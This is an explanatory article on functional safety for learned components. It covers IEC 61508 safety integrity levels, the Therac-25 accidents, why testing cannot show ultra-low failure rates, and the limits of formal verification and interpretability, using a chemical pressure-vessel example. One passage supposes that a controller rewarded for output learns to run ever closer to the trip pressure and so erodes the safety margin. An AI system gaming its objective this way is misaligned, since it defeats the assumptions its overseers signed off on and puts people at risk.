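# Keeping Learned Components out of Safety-Critical Functions and Limiting the Authority of Systems That Are Not Fully Understood

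## What the two principles say and the terms they use

Safety engineering aims to keep machines, plants and vehicles from hurting people. Two of its principles deal with components that nobody can fully analyse. The first is that safety must not depend on a component that nobody can show to work. The second is that a component nobody fully understands may have authority only over actions whose worst results people could tolerate. A component's authority is the set of actions it can cause without approval from anything else. Engineers developed both principles for conventional equipment and software, and now apply them to learned components, which are parts such as neural networks whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

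A design can satisfy one principle and break the other. A learned gas detector that only lights a lamp in a control room has almost no authority, but safety depends on it if the lamp is the only way the staff would learn of a leak. Under guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, an alarm and the operator who answers it become a safety-related system once a designer counts on them to fail less than one time in ten. If a plant has a separate, well-tested emergency shutdown, safety does not depend on its learned controller, at least until someone lets the controller change the shutdown's settings over the plant network. The controller then has authority over the one thing that was protecting people from it.

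### A learned controller on a pressure vessel

Suppose a learned controller runs a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. It reads temperature, pressure and flow, and adjusts the feed valve and heater to maximize hourly output. Engineers would describe this plant using terms from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, which HSE describes in its *Functional safety* guidance as the general benchmark of good practice. Rausand reproduces the definitions in *Reliability of Safety Systems*. The vessel, with its pipes and pumps, is the equipment under control. The control system takes signals from the process or an operator and makes the equipment run as intended. The learned controller is the part of the control system that manages production.

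A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the standard, gives an example in its overview (IEC, 2022): to prevent the rupture of a vessel, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. An engineer can test whether the equipment does this because the example specifies an event, a threshold, an action and a time limit. "Keep the vessel safe" would be no use as a safety function because it specifies nothing an engineer could test.

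The safe state here is a vessel with its feed shut and its pressure vented. Some plants have no safe state this simple because, as Rausand points out, some equipment stays safe only while it is being controlled. For example, a vessel whose reaction generates heat must still be cooled after the feed stops. HSE distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which needs a continuous supply of electricity and water.

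Following the dependence principle, engineers give the valve's trip, the device that acts when the pressure passes its limit, its own sensor, logic and valve. If the trip shared the controller's pressure sensor, a stuck sensor would give both the wrong pressure. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two protections that the designers had assumed were independent.

The authority principle applies to the controller itself. HSE distinguishes a trip, which acts after the plant passes a set point, from an interlock, which prevents a hazardous control action, whether an operator or the control system ordered it. An interlock that stops the feed valve from opening fully while the vent is shut removes that action from the controller's authority, regardless of why the controller chose it. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes a broader version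 for AI components, in which a supervisor function confines the component to a safe subset of its possible actions.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how reliable a safety function such as the trip must be. Each level sets one band for functions needed only in rare emergencies and another for functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. The first band is for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when needed. The second is for the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below are from Rausand, with the hourly rates also converted into years at 8,760 hours a year.

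| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | In plain words | Dangerous failures per hour | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 calls | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | one in about 11,400 to 114,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | one in 1,000 to 10,000 calls | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | one in about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | one in 100 to 1,000 calls | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | one in about 114 to 1,140 years |
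| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | one in 10 to 100 calls | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | one in about 11 to 114 years |

At a rate of one dangerous failure per 11,400 years, a fleet of 10,000 such vessels would have nearly one dangerous failure every year. The on-demand figure is an average over time, and engineers may take credit for regular proof tests and automatic diagnostics when calculating it, as the 61508 Association sets out in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). Testing matters because an untested trip can stay broken for years without anyone knowing.

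The calculation that picks the SIL is short. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, writes it as

PFD = F_t / F_np

where F_np is how often the hazardous event would happen with no safety function in place and F_t is how often people will tolerate it.

The first of these frequencies depends partly on the control system, and here the dependence principle takes a numerical form. Unless engineers have built the control system itself to the standard, Brown explains, they may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. The limit exists to stop people from making optimistic claims about the controller in order to get away with a weaker safety system. So the learned controller may have run for years without trouble, and the designer of the trip still has to assume that it will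 drive the vessel into danger about once in 11 years. If the owner will tolerate one rupture in 1,700 years, the trip has to cut the frequency by a factor of about 150. That gives a PFD of 1/150, or 0.0067, which is in the SIL 2 band. (The IEC's own example asks for SIL 2 with the same factor.)

An optimising controller can change the result of this calculation even if the trip itself stays the same. Suppose higher pressure yields more product, and the controller runs so close to the limit that it sets off the trip once a year. The same trip, failing once in 150 calls, would then allow a rupture about every 150 years. Meeting the owner's target would require a risk reduction factor of 1,700, which means SIL 3. HSE therefore asks designers to consider how ordinary control systems fail wherever those failures could increase the number of demands on the safety system.

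The SIL numbers work best for hardware that wears out, because engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures from experience. A systematic failure, in Rausand's definition, follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design or procedures removes it. Software errors are systematic, since the same inputs in the same circumstances produce the same error every time, in every copy. For software, a higher SIL therefore mostly means stricter methods of specifying, writing and checking. An HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, cited by the IEC, supports this emphasis. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44 per cent of cases, and more than 60 per cent of the failures were in the system before it entered service.

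### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine whose accidents are among the most widely cited in software safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Only eleven machines were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so much of what happened inside the manufacturer remains unknown.

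That manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build two earlier models. On both, the computer only added convenience to hardware that could run without it. The later of the two, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to keep its operation safe. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this work. *System Safety*, a teaching account of the case, describes many of the hardware interlocks as "removed", while Leveson and Turner write that AECL was designing a new machine and decided not to duplicate all the old protections. In both accounts, patients treated with the Therac-25 lacked some of the hardware protection that the earlier design had provided.

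The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used a far more intense beam, and a turntable had to put the right equipment in the beam's path for each type of treatment. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator who corrected a prescription within a narrow window of time could cause a mismatch in the software's settings. The machine could then fire an intense beam without spreading it out. This beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, so they indicated a low dose and the operator saw no sign of an overdose.

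AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch failure that its engineers could not reproduce. It modified the switch and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed.

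The best evidence for hardware interlocks comes from the Therac-20, the older machine, which contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the Tyler deaths. Its interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. This is close to a natural experiment, but it covers only one error, and a different one caused the second overdose at Yakima, Washington.

The second error also led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop accepting software corrections on their own. An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that his centre could not possibly find all the ways the software might fail. The agency asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable, and AECL also added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. The circuit works whichever error caused the pulse, so nobody has to find the error first. Leveson and Turner conclude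 that engineers should never give software sole responsibility for safety, or build a system in which one software error can be catastrophic. They are equally firm that the software was only one of several causes, alongside poor engineering practice and a slow response to the first reports. Three decades later, in *The Therac-25*, Leveson still complained that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

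### What differs in a learned component

The Therac-25 ran conventional software, which one programmer wrote in assembly language over several years with very little documentation. Even so, once people knew where to look, they could find the faulty instructions and rewrite them. The two principles are therefore older than the use of machine learning in safety-critical systems and do not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. Learned components make the principles more necessary, because engineers cannot use several of the methods that give them confidence in ordinary software.

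*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) uses automatic braking to show how learned components differ from ordinary software. In ordinary braking software, a designer decides in advance how the car will respond to its radar and speed readings and writes that response into code, which reviewers can check against the designer's intent. Nobody makes those decisions explicitly for a learned component, which determines its response in use, after testing and certification.

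Engineers can write down what they want from the vessel controller, such as high output with pressure below 2 bar, but no document specifies what it will do for each combination of readings. The training data take the place of that specification. A gap in the data is like an omission in a specification, except that reviewers can't find it by reading the requirements.

A neural network also has no readable logic, because its behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights. An engineer can print out the weights but will not find a line that explains why the controller opened the feed valve at 1.8 bar. The software methods prescribed for the higher SILs mostly assume a specification and code to compare with it, and a learned component has neither. Testing cannot fully make up for this, because demonstrating very low failure rates takes an impractical amount of it. Guidance was also slow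 to arrive, and Egawa and Mariani still described it as limited in 2022.

Learned components are also sensitive to inputs unlike their training data. Suppose the plant switches to a feedstock from a new supplier, and the vessel produces combinations of temperature and pressure that never appeared in training. A conventional controller applies its formula to the new readings. The result may be poor, but an engineer can work it out beforehand. With a learned controller, the engineer usually has to try it to find out. In Lohn's experiments, performance fell gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans, so the common description of such systems as brittle may be overstated. This is only slightly reassuring for a safety function, because the SIL bands are a factor of ten apart. A component that goes from one failure in 2,000 calls to one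 in 200 has dropped a whole level, possibly without any outward sign.

Using copies of one model makes this worse. Lohn notes that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way. A hundred vessels running the same trained model lack that protection, and the model could mishandle the new feedstock in all of them in the same week.

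Learned components also differ in whether they continue to learn after deployment. Engineers can freeze a model after training, so that its weights stay fixed while it runs. Test results then remain evidence about the model in service, but they do not cover conditions that have changed since the tests. A frozen model can therefore perform worse over time as sensors drift and vessels foul.

A model that keeps learning in use updates its weights from the plant's own data, so the controller in operation may differ from the one engineers tested. Even deliberate modifications are risky. In the HSE study, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20 per cent of the incidents. On the pressure vessel, if the training objective rewards output and does not penalise trips, the controller may learn to work closer and closer to 2.6 bar. The once-in-11-years assumption behind the trip's SIL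 would then stop being true after it had been signed off. The usual compromise is to record data from the plant, retrain the model elsewhere, install the new version only after a fresh assessment, and keep its weights frozen until the next one.

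## Why testing and inspection cannot show a learned component to be safe enough

Suppose the plant's engineers have frozen the weights of the vessel controller and want evidence that it will not put the vessel in a dangerous state. They cannot read its logic, so they run it and count the failures. A short calculation, which applies to any component, learned or not, shows how long they need to run it.

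### The test-time formula

Assume that dangerous failures arrive at random, at a constant rate of r an hour. The chance that the component gets through T hours without one is then e^(−rT). If this chance is very small and the component gets through anyway, the engineers have grounds for believing that its true rate is lower than r. They decide beforehand how small the chance must be and call it α. Setting e^(−rT) equal to α and solving for T gives

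T = −ln(α) / r

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. Engineers who want to claim no more than one failure in a million hours must therefore run the component for three million hours without a failure. If it fails once during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running continuously | 1,000 units in parallel |
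| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 per cent confidence means a component with a failure rate worse than the one claimed would have passed the test at most 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that this component is good enough, but that chance also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

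In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. By the formula, the first figure corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 band and the second to the lenient end of the SIL 4 band, so the full range runs from 300,000 hours to 3 billion. Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the certification company TÜV Rheinland, remark that even their own figures are hard to reach in practice.

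For a function that acts only on demand, engineers count demands instead of hours. The vessel's trip needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1/150, and showing that takes about 450 realistic demands without a failure. Engineers could run that many on a test bench, so testing is useful for modest claims. Showing a PFD of 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 demands without a failure.

### Attempts to shorten the test

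*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), the classic treatment of the problem, considers a flight-control requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this requirement would run for over 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli, of NASA, thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

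Programmers can also test a program, repair each fault that appears, and estimate its reliability by extrapolating from the improvement so far. In one program, removing the first six faults cut the failure probability from 0.98 per input to below 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults rarely show themselves, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

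Testing takes less time when a system receives inputs slowly in use and engineers can test them faster than that. If a system receives only one input a day and each input can be tested in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method gives a test of 1.32 years. This shortcut is unavailable for flight control, which takes ten or more inputs a second, as a learned component processing a video feed might.

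Another idea is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that an ordinary test may not expose the problem. If each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and pairs of versions fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, engineers could run the system for a century and most likely see no joint failure. They might then claim a joint failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one.

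Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that versions can fail together because some inputs are intrinsically difficult, so one version's failure on an input makes another version more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to networks trained on the same data, which also share any gaps in that data.

Their best-known result concerns a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They ask how likely it is to survive another t hours, for an observer who began with no opinion about its failure rate. The clean run makes high rates less believable, so each possible rate λ gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival, e^(−λt), over these weights gives

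P(no failure in another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Under this formula, a program that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 91 per cent chance of surviving another 100 hours, an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000. Observers must already have seen it run for a billion hours without failure before they can give it an even chance of surviving another billion.

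An observer who starts with a well-founded opinion can justify more confidence, but most of it then has to come from that opinion rather than from the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants a median of a million hours to failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million-hour figure before testing. A good record for the development method gives limited support. If n earlier products all met their targets, and the observer again began without an opinion, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

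### RAND's calculation for driving

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the test-time formula to autonomous cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by people in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years.

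This is a lower bound, because real cars will have some fatal crashes. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20 per cent safer than people, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about five centuries, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Testing for crashes of all kinds takes much less driving, because they are more common. The fleet could cover in a month the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to match the human rate for reported crashes. Test driving can therefore reveal quite quickly that a car crashes too often, but it provides little evidence about the fatality rate.

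Fleets have grown since 2016, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had reached 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. That is 62 per cent of the smallest mileage RAND gave for deaths, but no fleet had driven that far when the first driverless cars went on the road.

Zhao and colleagues show how much earlier evidence could reduce the driving needed to demonstrate that a car is safe. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case consistent with that belief. Suppose the goal is a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are. Under their theorem, the car must then drive about 69 million miles without a death if the assessor starts with 90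 per cent confidence in the goal, 273 million if the assessor starts with 50 per cent, and 477 million with 10 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the starting confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. These subsystems might not use machine learning, in which case conventional methods could verify them. The easiest way to gain confidence in the whole car is therefore to make its safety depend less on the learned part.

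### Why the formula is optimistic for a learned component

The formula assumes that each kind of input occurs as often in testing as it will in service. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other. For a learned component, the difference may be large. Three million hours without failure on the old feedstock provide very little evidence that a vessel controller will be safe with the new one. Braband and Schäbe would therefore require every copy of a learned system to operate in an environment similar to the one in which it was trained.

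A mismatch between the simulator and real operation does the most harm on rare inputs. Suppose that one hour in a million brings a condition that the simulator omits, such as a sensor icing over, and that the component fails dangerously in half of those hours. That alone gives a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, 500 times a target of 10⁻⁹. The component could run in the simulator for ten billion hours without revealing this failure.

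Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in their review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that engineers now have to trust the simulator and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer was right. The oracle for a braking calculation can be another program, but for a network that recognises pedestrians it is usually a person labelling pictures. Labels that are wrong once in a thousand cannot support a claim of one error in a million.

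Retraining also sets the count back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about ordinary repairs in 1993. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so engineers can trust the repaired program only after it has run for a long time. A programmer who changes three lines can at least argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, but retraining can change every weight in a network, leaving no unchanged part to support that argument. Zhao and colleagues have a method for applying some of the old evidence to the new version, but the assessor must be able to justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. A company that retrains every month may never accumulate enough hours on any one version.

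### What formal verification can prove

If testing takes too long, engineers can try to examine the component itself. Conventional software methods do not fit learned components, so *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), calls for alternative safety arguments. The most rigorous candidate is formal verification, which proves that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region, including inputs that no test would have tried.

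The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design used a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, an early version of which researchers compressed into 45 small neural networks with 300 neurons each. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks for properties such as advising a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They proved several properties and found an input that violated another. They also showed that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

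Each proof covered a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of advice. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) followed the networks through whole encounters. They assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings. If the description leaves out something that matters, the aircraft can still collide even though the proof is correct.

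Verifiers have since become much more powerful. By 2025, tools in the annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition could handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, and the competition's benchmarks had included one with about 138 million. At this size, the tools usually check local robustness, which means that one chosen picture keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Each result covers only that picture and its slightly altered versions. The largest language models have many billions of weights, too many for these tools to prove comparable properties of the whole model.

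Size is only part of the difficulty, since engineers must also be able to define the property they want to verify. For the pressure vessel, they can specify that the controller must not open the feed valve further when the pressure is above 2.2 bar. The inputs are a few physical quantities, and a verifier could probably check this property for a small network. Nobody can write a comparable definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so a verifier cannot prove that "the network detects every pedestrian". Writing about conventional aircraft computers, Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed with it in mind. The same principle applies to learned components and favours small networks with few inputs, each with a physical meaning.

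### What interpretability can certify

Interpretability research tries to recover the reasons for a network's outputs from its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps behind particular answers and reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can give engineers a reason to reject a component, for instance if a detector turns out to rely on the background of a picture. Accepting a component is harder, because the danger may lie in the part that nobody has explained.

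Interpretability has come closest to a certificate on very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. They then used their understanding of how the networks did this to prove a minimum accuracy. This guarantee covers only a toy task with a known right answer. An explanation of a large network does not yet come with a failure rate or a list of the inputs it covers, and a safety assessor would need at least one of these.

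### The comparison with people and ordinary software

Drivers, pilots and millions of lines of conventional code already do safety-critical work without anyone fully understanding them, so it may seem unfair to require that a neural network be fully understood.

Much of this objection is correct for large conventional programs. The rules for them rest on less evidence than their precision suggests. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's own guidance on airborne software, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could support one. Authorities certify the software on evidence of good practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself describes ultra-high reliability as difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of the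 standard still disagreed about what they could claim after following the methods for a given SIL.

An assessor may be able to argue that a small program contains no faults at all. A nuclear protection system, for example, can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. If the argument is correct, the program will not fail from a software fault even in a billion hours, so evidence that it has no faults can support reliability claims that testing cannot. Nobody can make this argument for an image classifier that got one picture in a thousand wrong in its acceptance test.

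Human drivers have a different advantage. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the human fatality rate is very well established. An examiner who passes a new driver after a short test relies on that record and on the new driver being similar to the people who produced it. A newly trained network is not part of any such population, and it is uncertain how closely it resembles earlier networks.

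A common reply to the objection is that human failures are familiar. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. Familiarity is useful because the police can test for alcohol and employers can limit hours. But it has not made driving safe. About 32,000 people were dying on American roads each year when Kalra and Paddock wrote. An autonomous car is also never drunk or tired. The reply shows that human failures are easier to guard against, but not that people are more reliable.

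Another reply is Lohn's point that people differ from one another while copies of a model do not. Those differences reduce common-cause failure among people but do not eliminate it. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were written by people working separately, yet they failed on some of the same inputs, because difficult cases are difficult for most people. Fog, for example, affects every driver on a road.

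The objection is strongest where people perform badly. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery. If people fail quite often at a task, even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk, and engineers can demonstrate moderate dependability. Littlewood and Strigini have never proposed a single numerical limit for all systems, and in 2011 they complained about readers who attributed one to them.

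For more demanding functions, the consistent answer is to restrict conventional software as well. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did this by never letting a designer assume a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed 10⁻⁷, so under that rule the remaining factor of 1,000 had to come from separate equipment that did not share the software's faults.

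## How standards keep learned components out of safety functions

An engineer who follows IEC 61508 rarely has to decide whether a learned controller is safe enough. The standard's allocation procedure divides protective work among pieces of equipment, and the engineer can assign all of it to equipment with a justifiable failure rate. The calculation then includes only how often the learned controller triggers that equipment, which people can measure.

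### Allocation step by step

For the pressure vessel, the work starts with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists the events that could hurt someone, such as a rupture, and everything that could cause them. Since nobody can tell what a learned controller might do, it is prudent to assume that it may give any command the valves and heater can carry out, in any combination and at the worst moment. That includes opening the feed fully with the heater at maximum, which no experienced operator would do. Under IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, the team must also consider malevolent and unauthorised actions. For a learned controller, these would include tampering with its training data.

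The team then defines a safety function for each hazardous event. Like the beam circuit added to the Therac-25, a function that responds to pressure works regardless of what made the pressure rise. The worst command still determines how fast the function must act. Suppose the vessel ruptures at 3.2 bar, and full feed with full heat raises the pressure by 0.2 bar a second. If a trip opens a valve two seconds after the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, the valve opens at 3.0 bar, which leaves a margin of 0.2 bar. If someone later fitted a pump that doubled the rate of rise, the vessel would rupture before the valve opened, even though the trip worked as designed.

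Next, the team decides what will provide the protection. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, 2024) summarises the order of preference in the IEC 61508 series. Designers first make the plant inherently safer, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for users last. The team therefore considers a narrower feed pipe before any trip, and the narrower pipe also reduces the harm a learned controller can do. Safety functions belong with the guards and protective devices, and the team assigns them to equipment with its own sensor, logic, valve and power supply. Data may only flow out of that equipment, so the learned controller can read the trip's pressure sensor but cannot change the trip's set point.

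The team must also decide how much risk reduction to credit to each piece of equipment. IEC 61511, the process industries' version of the standard, lets engineers claim that an ordinary control system cuts the frequency of a hazardous event by up to a factor of ten, provided that the control system did not start the event. A cautious team gives a learned controller no credit, counting it among the causes of hazardous events but not among the protections against them. The controller may well prevent many such events in practice, but nobody has to rely on it to do so.

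### A worked example

Suppose the vessel also has a relief valve, which the pressure itself pushes open, and which fails to open once in 100 calls. A rupture then requires a dangerous rise in pressure, a failure of the safety function and a failure of the relief valve. If the two protections fail independently,

rupture frequency = D × PFD_valve × PFD_function

where D is the number of dangerous rises, or demands, per year. The owner will tolerate a rupture frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 50,000 years. Rearranging gives

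PFD_function = 2 × 10⁻⁵ / (D × PFD_valve)

A conventional controller that causes 0.1 demands a year needs a safety function with a PFD of 2 × 10⁻², in the SIL 1 band. If a learned controller causes one demand a year instead, the required PFD falls to 2 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band.

| Case | Demands a year | PFD of relief valve | PFD needed from safety function | SIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
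| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻² (one failure in 50 calls) | 1 |
| Learned controller | 1 | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻³ (one in 500) | 2 |
| Learned controller, relief valve too small for its worst command | 1 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 50,000) | 4 |

Using the learned controller therefore requires a safety function ten times as reliable. That might mean a second pressure sensor, more frequent proof tests and stricter methods for writing the trip's software. The owner can compare the cost of these measures with the value of the extra output.

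The last case is easy to overlook. Engineers size a relief valve for the greatest inflow they expect, and for an existing plant they may have worked out that inflow from how operators and the old controller behaved. If the learned controller can combine feed and heat in a way that overwhelms the valve, the valve doesn't protect against that event, and the safety function has to meet SIL 4 by itself. Resizing the valve would almost always be cheaper than meeting SIL 4.

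If the engineers had instead credited the learned controller with preventing nine out of ten dangerous rises, because it did so in simulation, they would have put 0.1 into the formula and bought a SIL 1 function. If the simulation was wrong and dangerous rises actually occurred once a year, ruptures would occur at 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. Nothing in the plant would show this until the safety function and the relief valve failed together.

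The formula is also sensitive to common-cause failure. Suppose a sticky product blocks both the trip valve and the relief valve once in 10,000 demands. At one demand a year, this adds 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year to the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that the owner accepted, making the total six times the accepted rate. Improving the safety function's electronics would not help, because the fault is in the pipework.

Engineers can check the demand rate they assumed for the learned controller. By the test-time formula, three years of operation without a demand show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is at most one a year. Justifying the same treatment as the conventional controller would take 30 years without a demand on one vessel, or three years on ten similar vessels, and retraining would restart the count. Evidence that the assumed rate is too low can come sooner. If the true rate is one a year, the chance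 of four or more trips in the same year is only 2 per cent, so engineers who see four should redo their calculation.

If demands come more often than once a year, the limit on dangerous failures per hour applies instead of the PFD. A demand would then soon follow any dangerous failure of the trip, so unprotected rises happen roughly as often as the trip fails. In this example, the trip may fail dangerously up to 2 × 10⁻³ times a year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is still SIL 2. The requirement would be no stricter even if the controller set off the trip every week.

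### What IEC 61508 has on AI

Many engineers believe that IEC 61508 bans AI from safety functions. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, write that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. They say that row 5 of Tables A.2 and C.2 in part 3, the software part of the current (2010) edition, makes AI "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

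Table A.2 lists techniques for designing the structure of safety software, and row 5 covers only AI used to correct faults. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) points out that the entry for SIL 1 is neutral, and that part 7 of the same standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. The AI described in part 7 is a program whose rules engineers can derive from the specification and check against it, which fits the expert systems of the 1980s much better than a neural network. The neighbouring row, on software that rearranges itself after a fault, has the same grades, so the committee seems to have been worried about software that changes a system's behaviour while it is running, after the engineers have finished checking it.

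"Not recommended" is also not a prohibition, since an engineer may use such a technique after writing down the reasons and getting the assessor's agreement. Sovrano and Masetti also apply their reading unevenly. They treat ISO 26262, the automotive standard, as allowing AI because the standard does not mention AI. By the same argument, IEC 61508 would allow AI for any purpose other than fault correction, since it does not mention those uses either.

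But Sovrano and Masetti are nearly right about the practical effect. They list properties that AI may put at risk, including correctness against a software specification, freedom from design faults, understandability, predictable behaviour, and a verifiable and testable design. Safety software must have these properties whether or not it corrects faults. For example, a neural network that detects a hand near a robot's blade corrects no faults, so row 5 does not apply to it, but its developers would still have to show that it meets a specification nobody can write in full. Deleting row 5 would therefore change very little, because the ordinary software requirements already keep learned components out.

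Other documents of the period took the same approach. Becker and colleagues found that a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI covered safety-critical functions only by referring to classic ones such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone interrupts a beam. ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it.

### Technology classes and usage levels

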